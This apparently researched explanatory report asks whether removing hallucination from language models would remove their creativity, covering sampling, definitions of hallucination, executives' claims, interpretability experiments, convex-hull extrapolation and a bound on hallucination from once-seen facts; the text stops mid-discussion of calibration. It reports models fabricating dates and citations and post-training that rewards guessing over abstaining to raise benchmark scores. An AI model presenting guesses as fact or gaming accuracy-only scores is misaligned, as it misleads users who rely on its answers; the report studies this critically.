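# Would eliminating hallucination in language models also eliminate creativity and extrapolation?

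## What is a hallucination, and how does a language model come to produce one?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large ones, and people use them to answer questions, write code, summarise documents and compose fiction. A hallucination, in the usual sense, is a plausible falsehood that the model presents as true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained (declined to answer, for example by saying "I don't know").

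The word "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. The analogy is loose, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) says that a model's error differs fundamentally from the human experience. The process that produces these errors also produces stories and hypotheses, and people disagree about whether engineers could remove the errors and keep the rest. They disagree partly about how models work and partly about what the word means, because writers use it in at least four senses.

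### How a model produces text

A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns every token a probability of coming next. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, with each token's probability depending on everything before it:

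p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too", and the model gives "hot" a probability of 60%, "salty" 30% and "thin" 10%. Over many draws, "hot" will come up about six times in ten. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities before the draw. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Specifying hallucinations*, describes it as how uniform or spiky the distribution is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the three words get about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they get about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "hot" approaches 100%.

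No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The probabilities may reflect a great deal of knowledge, but the program samples words the same way whether the resulting sentence is true or false.

### Base models and post-training

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the words that actually come next get higher probabilities. They minimise the average of −log p(x) over the texts x in the training data, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to x. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that data. This stage produces a base model.

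OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text is not labelled true or false. The model receives only examples of fluent language, and it learns to predict the text of a novel, a court judgment and a mistaken forum post in the same way.

A base model makes a poor assistant. It may continue a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common in its data. In the second stage, post-training, developers teach it to answer by training it on sample dialogues and then rewarding the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. According to Kalai and colleagues, this stage should turn an autocomplete system into one that does not output confident falsehoods, except where they are appropriate, as when a user asks for fiction. They report that several post-training methods reduce hallucination, including cases where a model repeats common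 misconceptions.

Post-training can also encourage guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one training method. But a ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

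### From an unknown birthday to a confident date

Suppose a user asks a language model for the birthday of Marta Lindqvist, a hypothetical retired piano tuner whose name appears a few times in the training data but whose birthday never does. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat the date as a single choice, although a real model would pick the day and month separately.

The model has learned from its training that a date follows "was born on", but it has learned nothing that favours 3 May over 9 October for Marta Lindqvist. Suppose it gives 1 January a probability of 2%, because careless record-keepers use that date as a default, and divides the remaining 98% equally among the other 364 dates, or about 0.27% each. These probabilities quite accurately reflect the model's lack of information about her birthday. The program then draws a date at random according to these probabilities and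 gets 14 March, so the user reads "Marta Lindqvist was born on 14 March."

Now the same user asks about Albert Einstein, who really was born on 14 March. That date appears many times in the training data, so the model gives it nearly all of the probability, and the user reads the same sentence with a different name. The earlier answer had a probability of 0.27% and this one perhaps 99%, but the model outputs only the date it draws, so the two sentences look equally certain.

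Lowering the temperature does not fix this. At 0.5, the share of answers giving 1 January rises from 2% to about 13%. Near zero, the model gives 1 January every time, which is almost certainly still wrong, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for any person. Fixing the problem requires moving probability from the dates to another kind of reply, such as "I don't know", and post-training is one stage where developers can do that.

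Real models behave much like the imaginary one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Some researchers call this kind of error confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes its typical sign as incompatible answers when a user repeats the same question. The answers vary only if some randomness remains in the draw.

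A model can also assign high probability to a falsehood that was common in its training text and repeat it, so not all hallucinations start from an even spread of probability.

### Four meanings of "hallucination"

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the oldest technical meaning of the term to research on machine translation, where it referred to output unrelated to the sentence the system was supposed to translate. That meaning has little to do with truth. Researchers on summarisation then used the term for output that departs from a source the user has supplied. The narrow definition counts only output that contradicts the source, while the wider one also counts output that the source does not support.

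Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used the wider definition in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Their annotators compared 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries written by automatic systems. Most of these hallucinations added information rather than distorting what the article said, and over 90% of the additions were false. In one of the few true additions, a system correctly placed a London mayoral election in 2016, though the article never mentioned the year. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination, and they accept such additions when they improve the summary.

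Faithfulness is agreement with a given source, and factuality is agreement with the world. The added year was factual but unfaithful. The blog post *Two kinds of LLM hallucinations* discusses the reverse case, in which Google's AI-written search summaries once suggested adding glue to a pizza to keep the cheese on. The advice came from a joke on the forum site Reddit, so the summary was faithful to its source but not factual. The press called it a hallucination, although it was not one under the summarisation researchers' definition.

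A second technical meaning measures the output against everything the model had access to, meaning its training data and the user's prompt. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) defend this definition in *HalluLens*. In their example, a model's training data end in September 2023, and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. If the model answers Tokyo, the answer is false but isn't a hallucination, because it matches the training data. If the user instead supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games in Cape Town and asks where they took place according to that document, the answer Paris is true but is a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. With this definition, nobody has to settle what is true, but outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most leading models have trained on it.

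Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the term its broadest meaning when he wrote of large language models (LLMs) in December 2023 that "hallucination is all LLMs do". In his view, every output is a kind of dream, and people call it a hallucination only when it is false.

Liu and colleagues try to sort out the definitions of hallucination by asking which "reference world" each one assumes. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the prompt, but correct if it is the real world. In their own definition, they split an output into separate claims and count it as a hallucination if at least one claim is false in the chosen world. They label a claim that nobody can check "unknown". They also keep any hedges in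 the claims, since "X is likely true" is not the same claim as "X is true".

Three outputs show how much the four meanings differ. The first is a short story, written on request, about a lighthouse keeper who never existed. The second is 75,262, the correct answer to 48,317 + 26,945, a sum we assume is not in the training data. The third is a citation ChatGPT gave when Kalai and colleagues asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. Both the title and the year were wrong.

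| A hallucination is … | Short story | Correct new sum | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a plausible falsehood presented as true | No | No | Yes |
| output not grounded in the training data or prompt | Depends on "grounded" | Depends on "grounded" | Yes |
| output that contradicts a given source | No | No | No, as the user gave no source |
| any output at all | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether the correct sum in the second row is a hallucination depends on what "grounded" means. If it means that some text in the data states the answer, the sum is a hallucination, and so is every correct answer to a question nobody has written about before. If it also covers what follows from the data, the sum is grounded. Maynez and colleagues adopted this looser rule for summaries, counting anything a reader can infer from the article as supported. The story is harder to classify because it does what the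 prompt asked, but nothing in the data supports the keeper's existence.

The definition in the third row doesn't count the invented citation as a hallucination, so it is reasonable for summarising tools but poor for a chatbot that answers questions from memory.

Under the first row's definition, a story is not a hallucination because nobody presents it as true. Its sentences look like assertions but aren't in the ordinary sense, so "Marta Lindqvist was born on 14 March" would be harmless in a novel. This report uses "hallucination" in this first sense unless a source uses another. "Fabrication" is a narrower term for specific detail, such as a date, a citation or the name of a function in a program, that a model produces without support and presents as real.

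### Creativity, interpolation and extrapolation

Psychologists have proposed more than a hundred definitions of creativity. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, find agreement that a creative product is both new and useful. This excludes a random string of letters, which is useless, and a perfect copy of *Hamlet*, which is not new. Usefulness depends on the purpose. The false dissertation title is useless to someone looking for the dissertation, but a novelist who needed a thesis title for a character might use it.

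The psychologist J. P. Guilford, whose 1950 address to the American Psychological Association started the modern study of creativity, later distinguished two ways of solving problems. Divergent production is a wide search for many possible answers to an open question, such as what one could do with a brick. Convergent production is a narrow search for the one answer that fits, such as the solution to a crossword clue. Tests of divergent thinking usually count the answers and score how rare they are, how many categories they fall into and how much detail they contain. None of those scores depends on whether an answer is correct. Convergent tasks require a correct answer, and much of the creativity people want from a model in mathematics or programming is convergent.

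Generalisation means answering correctly on cases that were not in the training data, as with the new sum. Its two forms are interpolation and extrapolation. Interpolation is answering for a case between known examples, such as estimating the price of an 80-square-metre flat from the prices of a 60-square-metre flat and a 100-square-metre flat in the same street. Estimating the price of a 900-square-metre mansion from those two flats is extrapolation, which is answering for a case beyond the known examples.

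It is easy to see whether a new floor area lies between old ones or outside them all, but no single scale shows this for a new question in language. Lambert's essay in Interconnects lists this among the unsettled points in the discussion of hallucination. For some questions, the distinction doesn't help. Marta Lindqvist's birthday does not lie between her neighbours' birthdays or beyond them in any useful sense, and a model that had all of theirs would be no closer to hers. A fact like this, which no pattern in the data determines, is an arbitrary fact.

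## Why do some people hold that hallucination and creativity cannot be separated?

The idea that a language model's errors and inventions cannot be separated became popular in 2023, mostly through short remarks by people who build or sell these models. The best-known remarks all came with qualifications.

In February 2023, soon after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote "Hallucinations = creativity" in a post that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog. He reasoned that Bing looks for the most probable continuation of a text, which sometimes nobody has written before. Microsoft could clamp down on hallucinations, but he called the result "super-boring", because the chatbot then kept answering "I don't know" or only repeated the search results, which could be wrong as well. He did think Bing's tone needed fixing,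 because it sounded too confident in such cases.

In New Delhi that June, Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent South Asian recipes, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that hallucination becomes a serious problem when it gets into a recipe. Altman replied, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will …*, that there is "a balance between creativity and perfect accuracy" and that a model would have to learn which of the two a user wants. He expected the problem to be much smaller within about two years.

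Altman went further in September 2023, in a conversation with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive. A few hours earlier, Benioff had told the audience at his company's conference, "They call them hallucinations. I call them lies." ITPro's *AI, hallucinations and Foo Fighters at Dreamforce 2023* presents the two men as opponents. According to the edited transcript in Salesforce's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman told Benioff that much of the value of these systems is "heavily related to the fact that they do hallucinate". He said that people who only want to look something up already have databases. OpenAI could train a model to say only what it was 100% sure about, but he called that "the naive thing" and thought the model would lose its "magic". He wanted models to be "creative when you want and factual when you want". Later in the conversation, he described intelligence as including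 the ability to hallucinate and come up with new ideas, and a feedback loop for testing them.

In a December 2023 post, Karpathy wrote that hallucination is all language models do. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports that he contrasted a language model, which is "100% dreaming" and has a hallucination problem, with a search engine, which is "0% dreaming" and has a creativity problem because it only returns documents that already exist. He called hallucination the model's "greatest feature". But Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* also quotes him distinguishing a language model from an assistant such as ChatGPT, which is a larger system with a model inside it. An assistant can fetch documents for the model to read, compare several of its answers, or use other programs. Karpathy thought that assistants do have a hallucination problem and that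 developers should fix it.

Other executives made similar claims with fewer reservations. Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper, whose software helps marketing firms write pitches, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave customers ideas they would never have thought of. In May 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called hallucination in some ways an "inherent feature" and linked it to the models' creativity, according to 80 Level's *Google's CEO Doesn't Know When Its AI Will Stop Hallucinating*. The view still has academic defenders. Galitsky (2026), in *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, concludes that developers of trustworthy creative AI should control hallucinations through structured reasoning rather than try to eliminate them outright.

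None of these remarks is a full argument, but together they suggest one:

1. A language model produces all its output, true or false, by one process.
2. Whatever the model produces beyond the facts it has stored may be false.
3. New ideas go beyond stored facts.
4. So anyone who suppresses what may be false also suppresses new ideas.

### Does one process produce both?

The first premise is true in one sense, because the program draws each word from a set of probabilities whether it is writing a sonnet or a date of birth.

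People who dislike language models accept this premise too. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that language models "only ever make things up", so that when their text is correct, "that is by chance". She concluded that nobody can fix hallucination. "By chance" is too strong, though. A model that gives Einstein's birthday correctly is not guessing as it does with Marta Lindqvist's. It draws its answer the same way in both cases, but the probabilities differ, and developers can change them for one kind of question without necessarily changing them for another.

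The premise would be more worrying if a model used the same internal parts to invent stories and to get facts wrong. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad et al., 2026) provides the best evidence so far that it does, at least partly. Glazer and colleagues studied two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each consists of many components whose outputs add up to an internal representation of the text. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its average output, and measured how much less creative the model's stories became. They measured creativity by "surprise", the average distance in meaning between consecutive sentences of a story, and by having a larger model judge the stories.

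They then took the ten components that mattered most to creativity in each model and damped them, again one at a time, while the model answered trivia questions and questions that people had typed into a search engine. For comparison, they also tried damping 200 components picked at random. Damping several of the ten raised the share of correct answers, and by much more than damping the random components did.

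In a second experiment, they asked each model for two kinds of story using the same three words. For example, with the words petrol, diesel and pump, one prompt ruled out a story about filling a car at a petrol station, and the other asked for a straightforward story. They took the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two as a "creativity direction". Adding it while the model answered trivia questions made the answers less accurate, and subtracting it made them more accurate. When the model wrote stories, adding it raised the surprise score and subtracting it lowered the score.

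They found a "hallucination direction" in the same way, by comparing wrong trivia answers with right ones. Its similarity to the creativity direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. As a control, they compared the creativity direction with one that separates positive from negative film reviews, and got −0.46 in Qwen and −0.07 in Llama.

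This is evidence of a causal link inside the models, which is more than earlier work had shown, but it doesn't show that the link is unbreakable. Both prompts behind the creativity direction asked for fiction, so the direction separates unusual stories from ordinary ones rather than inventing from reporting. It may partly track how far a text departs from the most predictable words. Departing from them helps a story and usually spoils a trivia answer, which would explain the results without any deeper connection. The surprise score also rises with leaps between sentences, whether or not they improve the story. Only some of the ten components showed the trade-off clearly, so part of what supports creative writing may not reduce accuracy.

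Glazer and colleagues call the trade-off a structural property of current models, but they suggest ways around it, such as routing creative and factual requests differently or training models to keep the two apart. Their experiments cover creative writing and, more briefly, tests of divergent thinking. They leave open whether the trade-off extends to scientific ideas or problem-solving.

### Are hallucinations more like stories?

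Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, looked for a connection between hallucination and creativity in the text itself. They prefer the word "confabulation" because people also fill gaps in their memory with plausible detail, usually without meaning to deceive. They think this storytelling impulse helps people make sense of things and communicate, and that developers who remove it from language models risk losing something valuable along with the errors.

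To test part of this idea, they trained a program to recognise stories, using posts from Reddit that experts had labelled. It gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles a story. They applied it to replies from three collections of dialogues that researchers use to study hallucination. The average scores were:

| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Hallucinated | Truthful |
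|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies scored higher in all three collections. The gap is about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores vary) in FaithDial and BEGIN, but only about a tenth in HaluEval, the only collection where a modern chatbot wrote all the hallucinated replies. The FaithDial gap comes entirely from text written by people, so it may reflect how people chat more than how models work.

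Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies tended to fit their conversations better, according to an automatic measure of coherence. The relationship was statistically significant, but the story score predicted almost none of the differences in coherence (pseudo-R² = 0.004). They do not claim that storytelling causes coherence, and they say they still need to test with human readers whether story-like errors benefit anyone.

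A follow-up paper, *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, 2026), applies the idea to gaps in historical records. The researchers gave models a timeline of a person's life with one event hidden and asked them to supply the missing event. The aim is controlled speculation that historians can use without losing accuracy. If a historian reads the result as speculation, nobody has presented it as true, so it is not a hallucination in the usual sense.

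### Does new mean doubtful, and does doubtful mean false?

The second premise, that anything beyond the stored facts may be false, is correct but weak. Stored facts may be false too, and the chance of error beyond them varies widely. A model goes beyond its stored facts both when it adds a pair of numbers for the first time and when it guesses a stranger's birthday. The sum follows from rules the model may have learned, but the birthday guess is almost certainly wrong.

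Scientific ideas lie between these cases, and some are more doubtful than others. In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models generate 32,400 new scientific concepts in three technical fields, and collected 1,080 human judgments. Most such concepts could not be checked against existing evidence, so the researchers sorted them by how new they were and how far they could be verified in principle. They distinguished "creative synthesis" from "groundless fabrication" and placed 4.7% in the first class. That share was similar across models, fields and generation methods. In a further test, models came close to some real concepts that scientists introduced only after the models' training data ended, although the models were given the elements to combine.

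The 4.7% figure partly supports both sides. A developer who blocked every unverifiable output would lose some promising ideas. But the promising ideas are a small minority, and if researchers can tell them apart from groundless ones, a developer need not keep or discard all unverifiable outputs. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) draws a similar distinction between "defective" hallucinations, which contradict established facts or scientific principles, and "intelligent" ones, which depart from reality but rest on plausible reasoning. The two do not simply rise and fall together, and the right constraints may preserve or even increase the intelligent kind.

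The third premise, that new ideas go beyond stored facts, is true of most ideas worth having. But a tune, a slogan or a plan for a garden is neither true nor false, so inventing one does not risk a false statement. A hypothesis can be false, but a scientist who offers it as a hypothesis is not claiming that it is true.

Jiang and colleagues, whose survey cites Altman in support of the link between hallucination and creativity, make the best-known appeal to the history of science. They compare factual hallucinations with Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves around the Sun, which people at first dismissed as an error. They compare a model's departures from its instructions with Alexander Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin. The Copernicus comparison doesn't work well, because his claim was true. His case is a good reason not to train a model to reject whatever most people disbelieve,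 but it gives no reason to value false statements. In Fleming's case, the mould got into his dish by accident, but he correctly observed that it killed the bacteria.

### What would it mean to eliminate hallucination?

Whether eliminating hallucination would also eliminate creativity depends on what a developer suppresses. "Eliminate hallucination" could mean that a model must never output anything uncertain, never output anything ungrounded, or never assert a falsehood. An "ungrounded" claim could be one that no source states or one that doesn't follow from the sources. The table shows which outputs each rule would allow.

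| Rule | A requested story about an imaginary lighthouse keeper | A correct new sum | A hypothesis offered as a guess | An invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never output anything uncertain | No | Only if the model can check it | No | No |
| Never output what no source states | No | No | No | No |
| Never output what doesn't follow from the sources | No | Yes | No | No |
| Never assert a falsehood | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

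If developers banned all uncertain output, the argument's conclusion would nearly follow. A story can continue in thousands of ways, none of them certain, and a hypothesis is uncertain by definition. Altman was right to call this rule naive, and Parakhin's dull version of Bing was a step toward it. But the rule would still allow results that are both new and certain, such as a proof that the model has checked line by line, so it would not end all convergent creativity.

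A strict ban on ungrounded output turns the model into Karpathy's search engine. Kalai and colleagues mention this case when they discuss models that make no errors. One such model reproduces an error-free collection of texts it has memorised, and another always answers "I don't know". Neither could write a new story or solve a new problem. A looser ban does much less damage, because the model can still draw conclusions, including ones nobody has drawn before. It would lose fiction, unless the user's request counts as grounding, and every hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence.

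If the rule is only that a model must not assert falsehoods, it doesn't follow that hallucination and creativity are inseparable. The model can still write the story about the lighthouse keeper, which asserts nothing about real lighthouses, and it can still offer the hypothesis if it labels it as a guess. The rule does create difficulties. A model that doesn't answer when it is unsure will withhold some answers that would have been right, and it will have to present many extrapolations as estimates. Being honest about its confidence won't make it follow the rule perfectly, because it can be confident and wrong. It could comply by hedging every sentence, but then it would be of little use. These difficulties affect how many questions the model answers and how well it must judge its own reliability, but they don't limit what it can imagine.

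Seen this way, Altman and Benioff disagreed less than it seemed. When Benioff used the word "lies", he was complaining about false assertions, while Altman was defending uncertain output, which can be kept even if false assertions are banned. Parakhin's remark about tone also fits, because if Bing had offered a wrong guess as a guess, it would not have hallucinated in the sense of presenting a falsehood as true.

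### Searching and judging

Oliver Bown, who studies computational creativity at the University of New South Wales, answered Altman in an essay that Nautilus published in November 2023 as *When AI Hallucinates*. The version on the MIT Press site is titled *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*. Bown's basic objection is that people are good at creative work without getting their facts wrong. He writes that our brains can generate ideas freely "without mistaking our imagination for fact".

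Bown explains this with the view, which he finds widely shared among psychologists, that creativity is a kind of search. A creative problem has no known recipe, so a person has to produce candidates and judge them. The search is blind, but it need not be random. Bown compares it to a radar beam, which sweeps the sky in an orderly circle regardless of where the aircraft are. Brainstorming deliberately separates producing ideas from judging them. Participants first produce as many ideas as they can without criticizing them, and only then choose among them.

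On this account, many of the candidates can be wrong without doing harm. A hallucination occurs only when a wrong candidate gets past the judging stage and reaches the user as a fact. Developers could therefore improve how candidates are judged without changing how they are produced. Bown thought that ChatGPT in 2023 was a strong generator of ideas whose users had to do the final judging. He gives the example of a supermarket's recipe app whose output nobody judged, and which suggested drinking an "aromatic water mix" that would have produced chlorine gas.

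His evidence comes from people, so it shows that one mind can be both creative and accurate, but not that anyone knows how to combine the two in a language model. He did see signs that the gap was narrowing, such as a version of ChatGPT that wrote code, ran it and adjusted its next step to the result. He also grants that temporarily suspending disbelief may help creativity.

Some defenders of hallucination also think of discovery as generating ideas and then checking them. Raza Habib, a co-founder of the AI company Humanloop, said in Fortune (2024) that to create new knowledge, models must be "conjecture machines" that propose strange and novel things, which must then be filtered. He also thought hallucination could be solved within a year. These views are compatible because a model can propose an idea for checking without asserting that it is true.

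### Old ideas presented as new

Another reply goes further and holds that hallucination is bad for creativity. To make something new, you have to know what already exists, and a model that confuses real things with unreal ones will have trouble telling which of its ideas are original. When people ask language models for new recipes, musical genres or inventions, the models often suggest things that somebody has already made or proposed. For example, a model asked for a new kind of umbrella that won't turn inside out in the wind might propose a canopy with vents, which shops have sold for years.

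On this view, the same fault leads a model to invent a citation and to present the umbrella as a new idea. In both cases, the model is wrong about what already exists. If so, correcting the cause of hallucination would also make models more creative, and a method that reduced false statements without improving the quality of new ideas would leave the underlying fault in place.

The argument is right that "this is a new invention" is an assertion, and that it is a hallucination when it is false. But a model can hallucinate less without becoming more original. It can make fewer false statements simply by abstaining more often, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did in OpenAI's comparison, without learning anything more about umbrellas. Even knowing every existing umbrella doesn't give anyone an idea for a new one, although it helps in discarding stale ideas.

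*The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that measuring how much hallucination contributes to creativity requires knowing how creative a model is without it. It therefore proposes an imaginary model with zero hallucination as the baseline, much as absolute zero anchors the temperature scale. The column predicts that such a model would still be creative, "albeit predictable".

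The column reports no experiment, and nobody has the perfect model it describes. Its prediction is also hard to assess without knowing which rule the model follows. A model that could say only what it was certain of would be predictable, but one that only avoided false assertions could still write fiction as strange as its users wanted. The proposal is still useful because it treats hallucination's contribution to creativity as something to measure, and that contribution might turn out to be small.

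In September 2025, two years after Altman's conversation with Benioff, OpenAI took a different position from his. Kalai and colleagues listed "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a common misconception, and replied that they are not, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". They added that abstaining can be easier for a small model than for a larger one. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must estimate how reliable its answer is. They acknowledged that GPT-5, then OpenAI's new model, still hallucinated.

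## When does going beyond the training data give a sound answer, and when a fabrication?

The argument that hallucination and creativity cannot be separated depends partly on how doubtful a model's answers become when they go beyond its training data. Some of these answers are as reliable as a sum, while others are fabrications, such as invented birthdays. A simple test that told them apart would let developers block only the fabrications. The geometry of large datasets rules out the most obvious test, which is whether a question lies within the range of the training examples (interpolation) or beyond it (extrapolation).

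### Inside and outside the examples

When floor area is the only measurement, the test is whether a new flat lies between two known flats. With two measurements, the test is whether it lies inside the known flats' convex hull. If each known flat is a pin on a board, with its floor area measured across and its building's age measured up, the hull is the region inside a rubber band pulled tight around all the pins.

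Suppose there are three known flats: 60 square metres in a 10-year-old building, 100 square metres in a 10-year-old building, and 60 square metres in a 50-year-old building. Their hull is a triangle. A 70-square-metre flat in a 20-year-old building lies inside the triangle because it is a weighted average of the three flats, with weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter. A 90-square-metre flat in a 45-year-old building lies outside. Its area and age are each within the range of the examples, but no known flat is both large and old.

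Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define a new case as interpolation if it lies inside the hull of the examples or on its edge, and as extrapolation otherwise. They show that when each example has more than about 100 measurements, almost no new case is interpolation.

A case lies outside the hull if it scores higher than every example on at least one weighted combination of the measurements. Each extra measurement adds more combinations on which it could do so. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N examples if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and inside it if N is above that. This threshold is about 50 examples for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

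*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) attributes the effect to where volume lies in high dimensions. In a disc, the outermost 5% of the radius holds about 10% of the area. In a 100-dimensional ball, the same outer 5% holds more than 99% of the volume, so nearly every point is close to the edge and few are surrounded by others.

The same is true of photographs. Balestriero and colleagues took three standard image collections and measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped towards zero as they included more pixels, long before they reached whole images. They then repeated the test on a trained network's internal representation, which describes each image with 512 numbers. With ten of those numbers, picked at random, about 90% of the test images from the ImageNet collection fell inside the hull. With 20 the figure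 was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

Networks of this kind classify new images very well, so by this definition they extrapolate nearly all the time and usually get the answer right. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input lies inside the hull of the training data doesn't indicate how well a model will generalise. Their experiments used images, but language models represent each token with thousands of numbers, so there is little reason to expect them to interpolate more. Correctly answering a new sum and inventing a stranger's birthday would both count as extrapolation, and a developer who blocked everything outside the hull would block nearly every answer, true or false.

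The definition has critics. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) uses the hull to assess how hard a prediction task is, but acknowledges that the method becomes useless when each example has more measurements than there are examples. For instance, the hull of two examples with three measurements each is only a line segment, and a new case will almost never fall exactly on it.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, makes a more basic objection. A village halfway along a curving coast road between two towns is between them for anyone driving the road, but it is off the straight line that joins them, and so outside their hull. Similarly, a network's internal numbers may lie on a curved surface with only a few dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small image classifiers whose last internal layer had 128 numbers,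 and used a second network to compress those into a handful. Four or eight were enough to keep the classifiers' accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this by showing that common ways of compressing data can make points look surrounded by others when they aren't. For example, no corner of a many-dimensional cube lies inside the convex hull of the other corners, but some corners land in the middle when the cube is flattened to two dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression did at least preserve the information the classifier needed, since the classifier remained accurate.

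The two papers agree that the hull of the training data is the wrong test. When Bonnasse-Gahot used 16 numbers per image, about half the test images fell outside the hull, but whether an image was inside did little to predict whether the classifier would be right. The distance to the nearest training example predicted this better.

Distance from the training data doesn't identify fabrication either. The question "When was Marta Lindqvist born?" differs only by a name from thousands of questions whose answers are in the training data, and the false reply differs only by a name from the true sentence about Einstein. Yet the model has no information about when Lindqvist was born.

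Even a cautious prediction can lead to a fabrication. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* found that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions tend to approach a constant, often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a birthday, that guess would be a nearly even spread of probability over the year, but the program still picks a single date from it.

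### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked how often a model should be expected to produce falsehoods even if its training data were perfect. They consider "factoids", which are plausible claims that may be true or false, such as a sentence saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model composes whole sentences of this kind by itself, nearly all of them will be false.

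They assume that each training document contains at most one factoid, that every factoid in the data is true, and that false factoids far outnumber true ones. Their most important assumption is that the training data gives no reason to think one unseen factoid is more likely to be true than another.

The bound rests on Alan Turing's method, published by I. J. Good in 1953, for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once. If we pick one of the 100 at random and imagine that it came last, there is a 20% chance that its species would have been new to her. So 20% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species.

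Facts in training text can take the place of species. Kalai and Vempala call a fact that appears exactly once a monofact, and they divide the number of monofacts by the number of training documents to get the monofact rate. If the rate is 20%, then about 20% of the facts in fresh text from the same source would be missing from the training data. A calibrated model imitates that source, so it devotes about 20% of its own output to factoids it has never seen. It cannot pick out the true ones, and nearly all are false, so about 20% of its output is false. In symbols, with n training documents and a probability of at least 99%:

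hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids ÷ false factoids) − 7/√n

Kalai and Vempala call a model "calibrated" when its probabilities match the frequency of statements in real text. If we take all the statements to which the model gives the same probability, their average probability in real text should equal that number. More commonly, "calibrated" means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

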